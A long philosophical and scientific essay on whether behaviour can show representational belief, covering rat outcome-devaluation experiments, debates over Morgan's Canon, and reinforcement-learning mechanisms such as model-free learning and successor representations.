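# Can behaviour alone show that an agent has representational beliefs? Evidence from animals and AI

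## What is a representational belief, and what would it mean for behaviour to show one?

In philosophy and psychology, a belief is the state of taking something to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) includes among its examples the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk, which people can hold without thinking about them. We explain each other's behaviour by such states, and we do the same for animals and, more recently, computer programs. Whether behaviour alone can justify this practice is an old question. David Hume argued in 1739 that animals must have beliefs, because they behave much as people do when acting on beliefs. One standard reply, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, is that similar behaviour can have very different causes, as when a toy robot dog behaves a little like us.

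Two rats can press a lever at the same steady rate for different reasons, and counting the presses would not tell them apart. The first rat presses because each food pellet it earned in the past strengthened a link between its surroundings and the movement, until the surroundings alone were enough to trigger the movement. Nothing in this rat records that presses produce pellets. The second rat presses because it wants food and believes that pressing brings food.

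Psychologists think real rats can be in either condition. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, calls the first kind of pressing a habit and the second a goal-directed action. The usual way to tell them apart is to make the pellets unappealing to the rat and see whether it still presses.

### What makes a state a belief

The second rat desires food. It also has a belief, whose content (what the rat takes to be so) is that pressing brings food. The rat is mistaken if pressing does not bring food, but wanting food and not getting it is not a mistake.

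Beliefs and desires explain behaviour only in combination. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1991) argues in *How to read minds in behavior* that an animal's behaviour shows what it wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. This leaves room for far-fetched explanations, such as that a monkey screams because it wants to eat an eagle and believes that screaming will make the eagle drop dead. Bennett guards against such explanations by requiring beliefs to connect with what the animal's senses can pick up, and by holding that basic desires stay fairly constant unless something identifiable, such as a large meal, changes them.

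A belief is a state in which an agent takes something to be true, and which guides action together with what the agent wants. A *representational* belief is also a representation, which is an inner state that stands for some condition of the world, that the agent uses as standing for it, and that can be wrong about it. The possibility of error matters because many things vary with their surroundings without representing them. For example, a puddle shrinks as the day gets hotter, but it doesn't represent the weather because it can't be wrong about it.

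In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature and switches the heating on and off. If someone holds a candle under the strip, the heating goes off even in a freezing room. This defeats the installer's purpose, but the strip itself has made no error, because it has bent as any warm strip does. With a frog, the difficulty is deciding what its internal state represents. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it, whether they are flies or lead pellets. If the state in its visual system stands for a fly, the frog is mistaken when it snaps at a pellet. If the state stands for a small dark moving thing, the frog is right, even though it can't eat the pellet. The snap is the same in both cases, so it can't show which interpretation is correct.

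The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that an organism represents a condition when it contains a subsystem whose function is to enter a certain state only if that condition holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with marine bacteria that carry internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north tends downward, so bacteria that follow their magnets swim towards the sediment and away from surface water, where the oxygen is toxic to them. The magnets' function is therefore to indicate where the oxygen-poor water is, and a bar magnet held over the water could make them indicate it wrongly. Dretske did not count the bacteria as believers, because he thought belief required an integrated set of such subsystems, acquired partly through associative learning and ready to guide behaviour. He regarded the exact threshold for belief as a matter of terminology.

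If Dretske is right, it is difficult to tell from behaviour what a creature's inner states represent. Functions of this kind come from evolution or learning, so two creatures could behave identically from today onwards and still differ in what those states represent.

Suppose the experimenter now disconnects both rats' feeders, and both rats keep pressing for a while. The second rat now has a false belief that pressing brings food, whereas the first has a habit that no longer gets it food but can't be false.

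### Storing what to do and storing what follows

The difference between the rats has a more exact counterpart in reinforcement learning, the theory of how any system can learn from reward and punishment which actions to choose. In this theory, a *policy* is the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. At least in this box, the two rats share the policy of pressing the lever when it is there, but a different mechanism produces that policy in each rat.

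A procedural mechanism stores what to do, or how good it is to do it, without a separate record of what the action leads to. Habit is the clearest example. One commuter turns left at the church because turning left there has always worked out. Another turns left because left leads to the bridge and the bridge leads to the office. If they hear that the bridge has closed, the second commuter can choose another road at once. The first hasn't stored the connection between the turn and the bridge, so will have to drive to the closed bridge, probably more than once, before the habit weakens.

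Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe two families of learning that correspond to the commuters. In *model-based* learning, the agent learns which situation follows when it takes a given action in a given situation. To choose, it uses this information to build a tree of possible futures, adds up what each branch is worth to it now, and takes the best. In *model-free* learning, the agent keeps only a running estimate of the long-run reward that tends to follow each situation or action. After each step, it compares this estimate with the reward it got plus its estimate for the next step, which stands in for all the reward still to come. Value can therefore spread backwards from the food to the start of a long route, although the agent has stored nothing about where the route goes.

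The tree of possible futures soon becomes too large to search. Stored estimates take little computation to use, but they go out of date, and only new experience can correct them. Dolan and Dayan treat the two methods as ends of a spectrum, and in the human experiments they review, a mixture of both often fits the choices best.

The contrast between a false belief and a habit that cannot be false is less clear for a model-free learner, which learns by correcting estimates that can be too high or too low. Bielecka and Miłkowski argue in *Representationalism and Rationality* that learning from mistakes requires misrepresentation. If they are right, a model-free learner might well represent how good pressing is. But it would have no state with the content that pressing brings *food*, which is the belief at issue in the second rat. So finding a representation somewhere in an agent is not enough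 to show that the agent has the belief in question.

### Three claims about behaviour and belief

Someone who holds that behaviour shows belief might mean any of three things.

On one reading, behaviour shows a belief only if it *guarantees* the belief, meaning that nothing could behave that way without having it. This is a claim about what is possible, so a single conceivable mechanism that produced the behaviour without the belief would refute it, even if no animal has ever had one.

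A more modest claim is that the behaviour is *good evidence* for the belief. Behaviour is good evidence when an agent with the belief is much more likely to produce it than an agent without the belief. Plain lever-pressing is poor evidence because both rats do it. A rival explanation seriously weakens the evidence only if it is reasonably likely and predicts the behaviour about as well as the belief does.

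The boldest claim is that belief *consists in* behaving, or being ready to behave, in certain ways, and is nothing beyond that. If so, the right behaviour trivially guarantees belief. But behaviour could also guarantee an inner state without being that state. For example, if it turned out that only an agent with an inner model of its surroundings could perform some task, performing it would guarantee that the agent had such a model.

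Researchers can confuse these claims without noticing. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* applies a belief-desire framework to rats, in which an animal demonstrates belief by responding to changes in whether its action produces the reward, and desire by responding to changes in the reward's value. This is harmless as a convention for naming test results. But concluding that the rat has a representational belief requires a further argument that an animal without one would fail the tests. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defended criteria of this sort, but they claimed only pragmatic value for them, not logical force, and denied that any single experiment could be decisive.

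Which of the three claims is worth arguing about depends on what a belief is, and philosophers have three main accounts. According to representationalism, to believe something is to have an inner representation with that content in the right role. According to dispositionalism, it is to be disposed to act and react in the ways typical of that belief. According to interpretationism, an agent has the beliefs that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it.

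A representationalist who asks whether the rat's behaviour shows a belief is asking about a hidden cause, much as a doctor asks whether a rash shows measles. The behaviour can be evidence of the belief, perhaps overwhelming evidence, but it is not the belief itself. A dispositionalist asks how far the pattern of behaviour extends, such as whether the rat would stop pressing if it no longer wanted food, take another route to the lever if something blocked the first, and show surprise if no pellet came. If the rat would do all of this, the dispositionalist says it has the belief, whatever is happening inside it. An interpretationist asks whether attributing beliefs and desires to the rat captures its behaviour better than the alternatives do. For the first rat it does not, because "presses whenever it is in the box" accounts for everything the rat does.

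Now imagine a third rat that has every disposition of the second, down to the last twitch, and runs on a purely procedural mechanism. The dispositionalist and the interpretationist would credit it with the belief. The representationalist would refuse, and no further observation of the rat's behaviour could bring them together. (It may be that no such rat is possible. That would need showing.)

Even dispositionalists must infer belief from an experiment's results, because a disposition covers what the animal *would* do in countless situations and an experiment records what it did in only a few. Many present-day dispositionalists also count private reactions among the dispositions that make up belief, such as feeling surprised as opposed to looking surprised, and an observer does not see those.

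According to Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, the debate about animal belief has been driven mainly by theoretical disagreement about the nature of belief. This disagreement also affects method. Andrews and Radenovic (2012) argue that if belief is not representational, researchers should ask different questions and begin with animals in their own social and ecological surroundings. The same disagreement has reappeared over artificial systems. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, note that much of the classic literature granted beliefs to thermostats and chess computers only on a sufficiently dispositionalist view, and that language models might qualify under a wider range of theories if their representations prove complex enough. Shea's *Representation and Agency* calls an AI system "outcome-directed" if its behaviour reliably produces certain results, and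 "goal-directed" if real internal representations produce that behaviour.

Belief is hardest to establish from behaviour under representationalism, which *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) describes as probably the dominant view in recent academic philosophy.

### When the same behaviour fits two explanations

Evidence underdetermines a choice between explanations when it fits two or more of them. Halina, a philosopher at Cambridge, finds that the evidence for hypotheses about animal minds often does this. A 2006 experiment on rats shows how this happens.

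Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues taught rats that a light was followed sometimes by a sound and sometimes by sugar water, so the light was a common cause of both. Later the rats heard the sound without seeing the light. When the sound came on without their doing anything, they looked for sugar, as if they had inferred that the light must have occurred. When they had turned the sound on by pressing a lever, they looked less often, as if they understood that the light had not caused it this time. When the researchers used a different sound that had been paired directly with the sugar, it made no difference whether the rats had turned it on. Blaisdell's team concluded that the rats were reasoning about causes.

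Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, offer a more mundane explanation. The lever and the sugar were in different places, so a rat could not press the lever and visit the sugar at the same time. When Dwyer and two colleagues repeated the procedure and recorded both responses, visits to the sugar were low where lever pressing was high. But they did not reproduce the crucial contrast between the two sounds, so they could not test whether competition between responses explains it, and both explanations remain possible.

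In such cases comparative psychologists have traditionally used a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out in 1894. Morgan's Canon forbids crediting an action to a "higher psychical faculty" if one that "stands lower in the psychological scale" could explain it. Dwyer and Burgess apply it to the rats and decide against causal reasoning as the explanation. They concede that competition between responses does not show that rats cannot reason about causes; the Canon only puts the burden of proof on those who think they can.

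It is hard to say what "lower" means. It has been used to rank stimulus-response links below conscious thought, sensing below conceptual reasoning, and learning by association below everything else, but critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* find each contrast problematic. "Lower" also doesn't reliably mean "simpler". One associative model that may reproduce Blaisdell's results is so intricate that its predictions can be worked out only by computer simulation, while the causal-reasoning account yields them in a couple of lines. Dwyer and Burgess answer that the causal-reasoning account is short only because it leaves reasoning unexplained. Their reply is fair, but it leaves us without an easy measure of simplicity. Morgan didn't rely on simplicity either, writing that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth".

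A better defence of the Canon is that learning by association is widespread among animals, so it is a reasonable first guess about any of them. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich has pointed out that this argument is circular. If researchers choose association whenever another explanation fits the evidence equally well, association will seem widespread whether or not it is. Bennett, who had accepted a version of the Canon for years, came to think it was good advice only because most mentality on this planet happens to be fairly low-level.

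This seems about right. Researchers can use the Canon to choose which hypothesis to hold provisionally, but it adds nothing to the evidence. It also helps little with the two rats. A record that pressing brings food is a very small piece of knowledge, and it is far from obvious that it ranks higher on any scale than a mechanism that passes estimates of long-run reward backwards through time.

Bennett recommended looking for behaviour that only one of the rival explanations predicts, and considering their complexity only when they predict the same behaviour. Heyes and Dickinson add that researchers should not look for such behaviour in natural surroundings. Evolution has fitted animals to their usual circumstances, so even mindless behaviour will look sensible there. The experimenter has to arrange circumstances in which mindless behaviour would not look sensible.

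Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a pigeon that has learned that a small light signals food. The pigeon pecks at the light, which naturally suggests that it believes pecking brings the food. The experimenter then arranges for every peck to cancel the food. The pigeon gradually stops pecking, as it would if it had held that belief and revised it. But once it stops, food follows the light again, and this restarts the pecking. Heyes and Dickinson report that the cycle can often continue indefinitely.

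## What do outcome-devaluation experiments show about what a rat believes?

Heyes and Dickinson's pigeon keeps pecking even though this makes it lose food. In experiments on rats, psychologists more often keep an action's consequences the same and change how much the animal wants them, a method called outcome devaluation.

An early experiment from the laboratory of the psychologist Edward Tolman came close to this design. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) describes how rats ran a maze nine times for bran mash and on the tenth run found sunflower seeds, which they like less. On the eleventh run they were slower than before, and slower than rats that had only ever found seeds. They seem to have come to expect mash. But the rats found the seeds at the end of a run, so the poor reward could have directly weakened the habit of running, without the rats having expected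 anything.

### Train, devalue, test

In the standard experiment, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for a food such as sugar pellets. The experimenter then gives it the pellets with no lever in reach, and afterwards injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After several such pairings, the rat hardly touches the pellets. The experimenter then returns the rat to the lever and counts its presses in an extinction test, in which pressing produces nothing, so the rat never gets the devalued pellets by pressing.

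Because the illness happens away from the lever, it can't punish pressing, and the rat can't come to associate the lever with feeling sick. The extinction test provides no pellets, so the rat has only its earlier learning to go on. If pressing still brought pellets, even a rat that knew nothing about what pressing leads to would press, taste something disgusting and press less. All rats eventually slow down when pressing stops bringing pellets, so the evidence is how the rat's pressing differs from a control group's.

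The control rats need to be made ill too, since illness might leave a rat less hungry or less active in general. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, let hungry rats earn one kind of food by pressing a lever and gave them another kind for free. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and in strict alternation within each session in the other. Illness then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the rest, the controls, an aversion to the free food, so every rat had been ill and had gone off one of two familiar foods. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less in extinction than the controls did. Later tests, in which the rats learned to press again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a weaker aversion in the controls does not explain the difference.

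A stimulus-response habit would not produce this difference. Both groups had pressed for the same food, so the link between the box and pressing should have been equally strong in both, and nothing after training changed that link. The rats must have kept some information about which food they had been working for.

### Two actions and two foods

In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla improved the comparison by using each rat as its own control. The rats pressed a lever for one food, either pellets or sugar solution, and pulled a chain for the other. The researchers then paired one food with a mild toxin. Blaisdell reports that when the rats were back in the box, they cut back on the action that had earned that food and carried on with the other. A rat that merely felt unwell or had lost its appetite would have done less of both.

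An outcome can also be devalued without illness, by letting the rat have its fill. In 1998 Bernard Balleine and Dickinson trained rats to press one lever for a salty carbohydrate solution and another for a lemon-flavoured one, then gave them free access to one of the two solutions for an hour. In an extinction test straight afterwards, the rats pressed less on the lever that had earned that solution. Their information about each lever therefore included the taste of what it delivered.

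A rat might still press less after devaluation if it knew only that the lever signals pellets, and not that pressing produces them. A lever that has always come before pellets may attract the rat, much as the light attracts the pigeon, and the attraction could fade once the pellets lose their appeal. Later experimenters avoided this problem by using a single rod that rats pushed one way for one food and the other way for another. Devaluing a food reduced pushes in the direction that had earned it, even though the rod was the same object either way.

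### What long training changes

These findings hold for rats with moderate training. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the first group, but the second group pressed as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. Psychologists usually take this to mean that pressing had become a habit.

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, cite many later studies that replicated the effect. But they note that when two equally good actions are available side by side, behaviour stays sensitive to the outcome's value even after long training.

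This exception suggests that habits don't form simply because a rat has pressed many times. Dickinson's explanation is that a rat pressing steadily all session no longer has periods without pressing or food, so it loses the evidence that food depends on pressing. A rat that switches between two actions keeps getting that evidence. The reward schedule matters for a similar reason. Rats form habits more readily when food becomes available at intervals than when every press has the same chance of producing it, because pressing faster on an interval schedule brings little extra food.

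Dickinson and two colleagues found something similar in preschool children in 2011. The children performed two actions, each of which played a different short video clip, and the researchers then showed them one of the clips until they tired of it. Children who had practised both actions side by side preferred the action that played the other clip. Children who had practised one action at a time chose both equally, although they had performed the actions as often as the first group.

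Evidence that long training alone produces habits is weak in people, and so far much stronger in rats. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had pressed buttons for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people who had trained for a single day did not. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts to produce habits through longer training, including two attempts to replicate Tricomi's result. Perhaps people need far more practice than a laboratory can give them.

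The test shows what controlled the rat's action on that occasion, so failing it after 500 presses doesn't show that the rat has no belief about pressing. A rat that presses out of habit may still have the information that pressing brings pellets, just as someone who drives to their old office on the first day of a new job still knows about the new job.

### A criterion for desire and a criterion for belief

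Devaluation changes what the rat wants, so it tests only half of an explanation in terms of belief and desire. In 1990 Heyes and Dickinson proposed a test for each half. They argued that in such an explanation, the contents of the belief and the desire must make the action reasonable. The rat must therefore want the outcome and believe that its action causes it, since a rat that merely believes pellets are nearby has no reason to press. If the belief and desire together produce the pressing, changing either should change the pressing. So an action merits this kind of explanation only if it responds both to changes in the value of its outcome (the desire criterion) and to changes in whether it causes that outcome (the belief criterion).

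If a rat's beliefs and desires produce an action, changing them should change the action. Experimenters cannot change those states directly, so they change the food or the feeder and have to assume that the rat's beliefs and desires change accordingly.

For the belief criterion, they can use contingency degradation, which means giving the reward for free as well, so that the action no longer makes it more likely. A simple measure of how much an action matters is

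ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press),

where each P is the chance of food in a short interval, say one second. Suppose that food follows in 5% of the seconds in which the rat presses and never otherwise. Then ΔP is 0.05. If the experimenter adds free food in 5% of the seconds without a press, ΔP falls to zero, although presses pay exactly as often as before. A habit that feeds on rewarded presses should survive this, because the presses still pay. A rat that believes pressing brings food, and can revise that belief, has no reason left to press. Rats in such experiments do press less.

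However, free food also fills the rat up, and it can strengthen whatever the rat was doing when the food arrived, which then competes with pressing. Researchers can control for both effects by again using two actions and two foods, and giving away only one of the foods. General fullness and competing habits should reduce both actions about equally, but rats mainly give up the action that earns the food they now get free.

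An omission schedule goes further and makes ΔP negative, so the animal gets food only if it withholds the action. Wayne Hershberger built one for chicks. When a chick walked towards its food bowl, the bowl moved away twice as fast, and when the chick walked away, the bowl followed twice as fast. The chicks could reach the food only by walking away from it, but they kept chasing the bowl. By the belief criterion, a chick's approach to food is therefore not based on a belief that approaching will get it there.

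### Allen and Bekoff's objections

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff criticised this argument in 1995, and Heyes and Dickinson answered them in the same journal issue. One of Allen and Bekoff's objections was that the chicks still got food about 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works, since people persist with methods that work less often than that.

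Heyes and Dickinson replied by citing the pigeon, which stopped and restarted pecking twice in 40 trials. If occasional success were sustaining a belief that pecking brings food, some of that success would have to follow pecks. Instead, the pigeon resumed pecking after receiving food on trials when it had not pecked. That food restored the pecking even though it was evidence against the belief. This answers the objection for the pigeon, but it does so for the chicks only if their approaches also stopped and restarted in this way, as Heyes and Dickinson say behaviour on omission schedules tends to do.

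The pigeon may well believe that the light means food and peck because of that belief, just as a person who expects a blow will flinch without thinking that flinching helps. Allen and Bekoff made the general point that beliefs need not always work through reasoning about what an action will achieve, so a response could fail the criteria and still be a sign of belief. Heyes and Dickinson accept that this may happen, but ask how anyone could tell. A flinch that comes from a belief can look just like one that comes from a reflex. They think that to find out whether a bee's "cognitive map" has content for the bee, and not only for the scientist, one has to find some behaviour that is rational in the light of that content.

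I think both sides are right here, about different things.

If an animal fails an outcome-devaluation test, this shows that the action isn't driven by a belief about what it will achieve. The failure doesn't show what else the animal believes, and only some other behaviour could.

Allen and Bekoff also objected that the criteria neglect an animal's evolutionary history and natural ecology. Heyes and Dickinson feared that appeals to evolution would make belief explanations impossible to refute. People readily say that a sunflower turns because it wants light, or that a mimosa folds its leaves because it feels a touch. Anyone who thinks beliefs are real states should therefore be able to say under what conditions they would stop attributing them.

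Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, would rather not fix the conditions in advance, and draws a comparison with gold. People once identified gold by properties such as colour, density and hardness. If they had defined it by those properties, they would have prejudged questions that only the study of atomic structure could answer. This is a good reason to treat the two criteria as provisional, but not to do without criteria. Allen agrees that rough ones are needed to start comparing cases.

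The broadest objection was that no claim about an animal's beliefs can be tested on its own. If a rat keeps pressing the lever after devaluation, it may lack the belief, or the experimenter may have failed to change its desire for the outcome. Heyes and Dickinson agreed and had their own example.

### How a rat with the right belief can fail

In experiments published in 1988 and 1989, Dickinson and G. R. Dawson trained hungry rats to earn sugar water with one action and food pellets with another, then tested them when they were thirsty, without delivering either reward. Sugar water relieves thirst and dry pellets don't, so a rat that knew which action produced which reward should have favoured the action for sugar water. The rats did so only if they had previously had both rewards while thirsty.

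Without that last comparison, an experimenter would naturally have concluded that the rats were acting out of habit. But tasting the two foods while thirsty taught the rats nothing about levers or chains, so they must already have had the information about their actions. They had lacked experience of how good sugar water is to a thirsty animal. Balleine and Dickinson use the term "incentive learning" for the way an animal learns the value of a food by consuming it.

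Savanah's *Can Rats Reason?* retells a similar experience Dickinson had with illness. On holiday in Sicily, he found that watermelon from a market stall was excellent for thirst, and that evening he was horribly sick from drinking red wine. A couple of days later he went back to the market, thirsty, and discovered only on tasting the watermelon that it now disgusted him. He had come to associate the unfamiliar flavour with the sickness, but his desire for watermelon did not change until he tasted it again.

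Balleine and Dickinson reproduced this in rats in 1991. The rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and received lithium chloride either immediately, which produces an aversion to the sugar, or six hours later, which does not. Some rats in each condition then drank the sugar solution again and others drank water. In the extinction test that followed, Savanah gives these counts:

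| Illness after the sugar | Drink before the test | Lever presses | Visits to the food cup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | Sugar solution | 62 | 61 |
| Immediate | Water | 130 | 53 |
| Six hours later | Sugar solution | 120 | 110 |
| Six hours later | Water | 132 | 148 |

Illness immediately after sugar halved lever pressing, but only in rats that had tasted the sugar again. Rats that had drunk water instead pressed as often as rats with no aversion. If the rats had simply learned that sugar predicts illness, they should have pressed less without needing to taste it again.

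Visits to the food cup, by contrast, fell after immediate illness whether or not the rat had tasted the sugar again. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, suspected that the difference depended on how close an action comes to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Immediate illness reduced the second action but did not change the first. In a further experiment, every rat had been ill, and tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but did not change the second.

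This may also explain some contrary evidence. In the 1990s Rescorla found that pairing a food with illness just once reduced lever pressing and chain pulling, even though the rats hadn't tasted the food again. Balleine and colleagues point out that the rats in their own earlier experiments had to push open a panel to get at the food. Rescorla's rats didn't, so for them pressing was a step closer to eating.

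If they are right, the devaluation test can mislead in both directions. A rat that has the belief may fail because it has not yet learned to want the food less. A rat may also pass when the action tested is right next to the food, because cues associated with the food no longer attract it, whatever it believes about the action. Better evidence comes from testing an action some way before the reward, in a rat that has had the chance to learn the food's new value.

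### Does any of this amount to reasoning?

Dickinson argued in 1985 that a rat's knowledge of the relation between an action and its goal must have a form something like a proposition for the rat to draw a practical inference from it. Savanah disagrees, concluding from a review of research on navigation, metacognition, transitive inference, causal reasoning and goal-directed action that there is not yet enough evidence that rats can reason, although the 1991 experiment is probably the most convincing case.

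The rats' 62 presses after devaluation are compatible with their having worked out that the lever delivers a sickening drink. One of Savanah's objections is that such a rat should not press at all, but a weaker desire predicts only less pressing. Dickinson had already suggested that the remaining presses were habitual, and a mixture of habitual and desire-driven pressing would produce a partial drop.

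Savanah also proposes an alternative explanation based on the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance. An affordance is something an object offers an animal, such as a surface to climb or a thing to eat, and an animal can perceive it without having concepts. On this account, all the rats learn that the lever delivers something to drink, and those that taste the sugar again learn that it is bad for them and so press less, without any reasoning.

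But on this account, the rat still has a state to the effect that the lever delivers sugar, and this state combines with the sugar's present value to guide what the rat does. The state is wrong during the extinction test, when the lever delivers nothing. Savanah grants that rats most likely have mental representations and denies only that these must be abstract or conceptual. Anyone who thinks belief requires concepts will find that difference decisive, but on a less demanding view, the affordance account comes close to describing a belief.

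Requiring an agent to reason is stricter than requiring it to have beliefs. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) distinguishes acting on information in pursuit of a purpose from acting with the awareness that one has a reason. On Butterfill's view, rats, dogs and infants do the former but show no sign that they can reflect on their reasons. The devaluation results fit this description well, and nothing in them suggests that a rat considers whether its pressing is justified.

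Savanah proposes settling the matter with the Staircase Test. Rats learn separately to push two blocks (one twice as tall as the other), to climb onto the smaller block, and to find food on a high platform using a ramp. The experimenter then removes the ramp and leaves the blocks far apart. To reach the food, a rat would have to push the blocks together under the platform to form a staircase, which it has never done. Savanah would accept a single success as proof of reasoning and predicts that no rat will ever succeed. The prediction may well be right, but a rat that never builds a staircase could still believe that pressing a lever brings pellets.

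## Can a purely procedural mechanism pass the devaluation test?

The devaluation results rule out a pure stimulus-response habit, but that is only the simplest procedural mechanism. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several others, some of which adjust to a change in a food's value as quickly as any planner. If one of these works without a record of what pressing leads to, a rat could pass the devaluation test without believing that pressing brings pellets.

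### Why plain model-free learning fails

Take an agent in a hallway with two exits. Going left takes it through room 1 to food A, which is worth 10 to it. Going right takes it through room 2 to food B, which is worth 1. For a model-free learner, any gap between its old estimate of the reward still to come, V(s), and the estimate its latest step suggests, r + γV(s′), is an error, and it closes part of that gap:

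V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the agent has just left, s′ is the one it has reached, and r is the reward it got on the way. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap each update closes, and the discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, derives the rule by squaring the gap and adjusting V(s) slightly in the direction that reduces the square. An exact calculation would average over everything that might happen next, but the learner uses only what did happen, and the resulting errors average out over many steps. The agent can use the same kind of rule to learn a value for each action, which it needs in order to choose.

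After enough runs with no discounting (γ = 1), going left has a stored value of 10 and going right has 1. Suppose the agent then eats food A somewhere else and falls ill, so A is now worth 0 to it. The stored value of going left stays at 10, because the rule changes a step's value only when the agent has just taken that step.

The agent goes left from the hallway and arrives in room 1. Room 1 still has a stored value of 10, so there is no gap and the value of going left does not change. The agent then reaches the food, which is worth less than expected, and with α = 0.1 this lowers the value of room 1 to 9. The value of going left first drops on the second run, to 9.9. An agent that always picked the exit with the higher value would go left 38 times before trying the other one.

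A rat in a real devaluation test has even less to learn from, since the experimenter delivers no food. Pressing earns nothing whether or not the rat has an aversion to the food, so the rule predicts the same slow decline in both groups and cannot produce the difference that Adams and Dickinson found.

The agent could update its values faster by replaying old runs between sessions. But replay requires a record that room 1 came after going left and that food A came after room 1, and a procedural mechanism keeps no such record.

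### When the thought of a food triggers the action

Another possibility is that the thought of food triggers the action. Sanne de Wit and Dickinson discussed this idea, outcome-response theory, in a 2009 review of associative theories of goal-directed behaviour. In this theory, the box reminds a rat of pellets while it is learning to press, so it often has pellets in mind when it presses. A link forms from the thought of pellets to the movement. Later, when the box reminds the rat of pellets, that thought triggers a press. The rat presses with the food in mind, but it hasn't stored the information that pressing will produce food, because the link runs from the thought of food to the press.

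The idea has a long history in human psychology. *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* attributes it to ideomotor theorists such as William James, who wanted to explain how thinking of a movement's effect can start the movement.

On its own, such a link passes the devaluation test only if an aversion to the food also stops the thought of the food from triggering the action. An aversion does not seem to do this reliably. In 2004 Peter Holland played rats a sound that signalled a particular food, which made them press more for that food. The sound still had this effect after Holland gave the rats an aversion to the food.

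De Wit and Dickinson's associative-cybernetic model adds a link from the action to the food. Being in the box weakly primes the rat to press, and this priming calls up the thought of pellets. If the rat likes pellets, the thought excites a motivational system that strengthens the tendency to press until the rat does so. If pellets disgust the rat, the feedback suppresses that tendency. Every step is an association, and the rat does no reasoning. But the model passes the devaluation test only because it links pressing to pellets, and that link is a modest record of what pressing leads to.

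### Storing a forecast apart from the rewards

In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed a mechanism that comes closer to planning. Instead of storing how much reward follows an action, the agent stores how often each later situation follows it, and keeps a separate list of how rewarding those situations are. The stored forecast is the *successor representation*. To value an action, the agent multiplies the two and adds up:

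Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s′)R(s′)

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in situation s. R(s′) is the reward in a later situation s′, and the sum runs over all of them. M(s,a,s′) is the number of visits to s′ that the agent can expect after taking a, provided it then behaves as usual, with distant visits counting for less. For the agent in the hallway, again without discounting, the numbers are:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Food A | Food B |
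| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected visits after going left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected visits after going right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Going left is worth 1 × 10 = 10, and going right is worth 1 × 1 = 1. When food A makes the agent ill, only the reward for A changes, dropping to 0. The next time the agent stands in the hallway, left is worth 0 and right is worth 1, so it goes right. It passes the devaluation test without first having to go left again and find the food unrewarding. *Reward Bases* points out that an agent that has stored M can trivially recompute its values after any change in the rewards.

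The agent can learn M with almost the same rule that the model-free learner uses for reward. It keeps a separate running estimate for each possible later situation, with a visit to that situation taking the place of the reward. On this basis, *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* suggests that flexible, seemingly model-based choices come from computations like those of model-free learning. According to *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, there is a good deal of evidence that people and animals use successor representations, but how they acquire them is still unknown.

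An even simpler agent could leave out the rooms and keep a separate running value for each kind of food, weighting each value by how much it currently wants that food. *Reward Bases* develops such a scheme. Going left would have a value of 10 for food A and 0 for food B. Once the agent no longer wanted A, going left would immediately lose all its value.

None of these agents plans. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, distinguish a predictive model, which can answer almost any question about the future if the agent has time to run it, from a predictive representation, which is a saved answer to one kind of question. They show how the successor representation is a saved answer in this sense. Let T be the table of one-step probabilities, meaning how likely each situation is to follow each other situation while the agent keeps to its policy. Multiplying T by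 itself gives the probabilities two steps ahead, multiplying again gives three steps, and

M = T + γT² + γ²T³ + …

M therefore merges all the steps. It contains the information that food A follows going left, but not in a form that lets the agent separate the parts of the route and change just one.

### Changing the food and changing the route

Researchers can use this to tell a successor agent from a planner. They return food A to its old value of 10 and swap what the two rooms lead to, so that room 1 now leads to food B and room 2 to food A. They show the agent the change by placing it directly in each room, without letting it start from the hallway.

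A model-based agent learns that room 1 now leads to food B and room 2 to food A. In the hallway, it works out where each exit leads, finds that left now yields a reward of 1 and right a reward of 10, and switches to going right. The successor agent also updates its forecasts for the rooms. But its forecast for going left still includes one visit to food A, because it has not gone left since the change. It therefore values left at 10, goes left, and gets food B.

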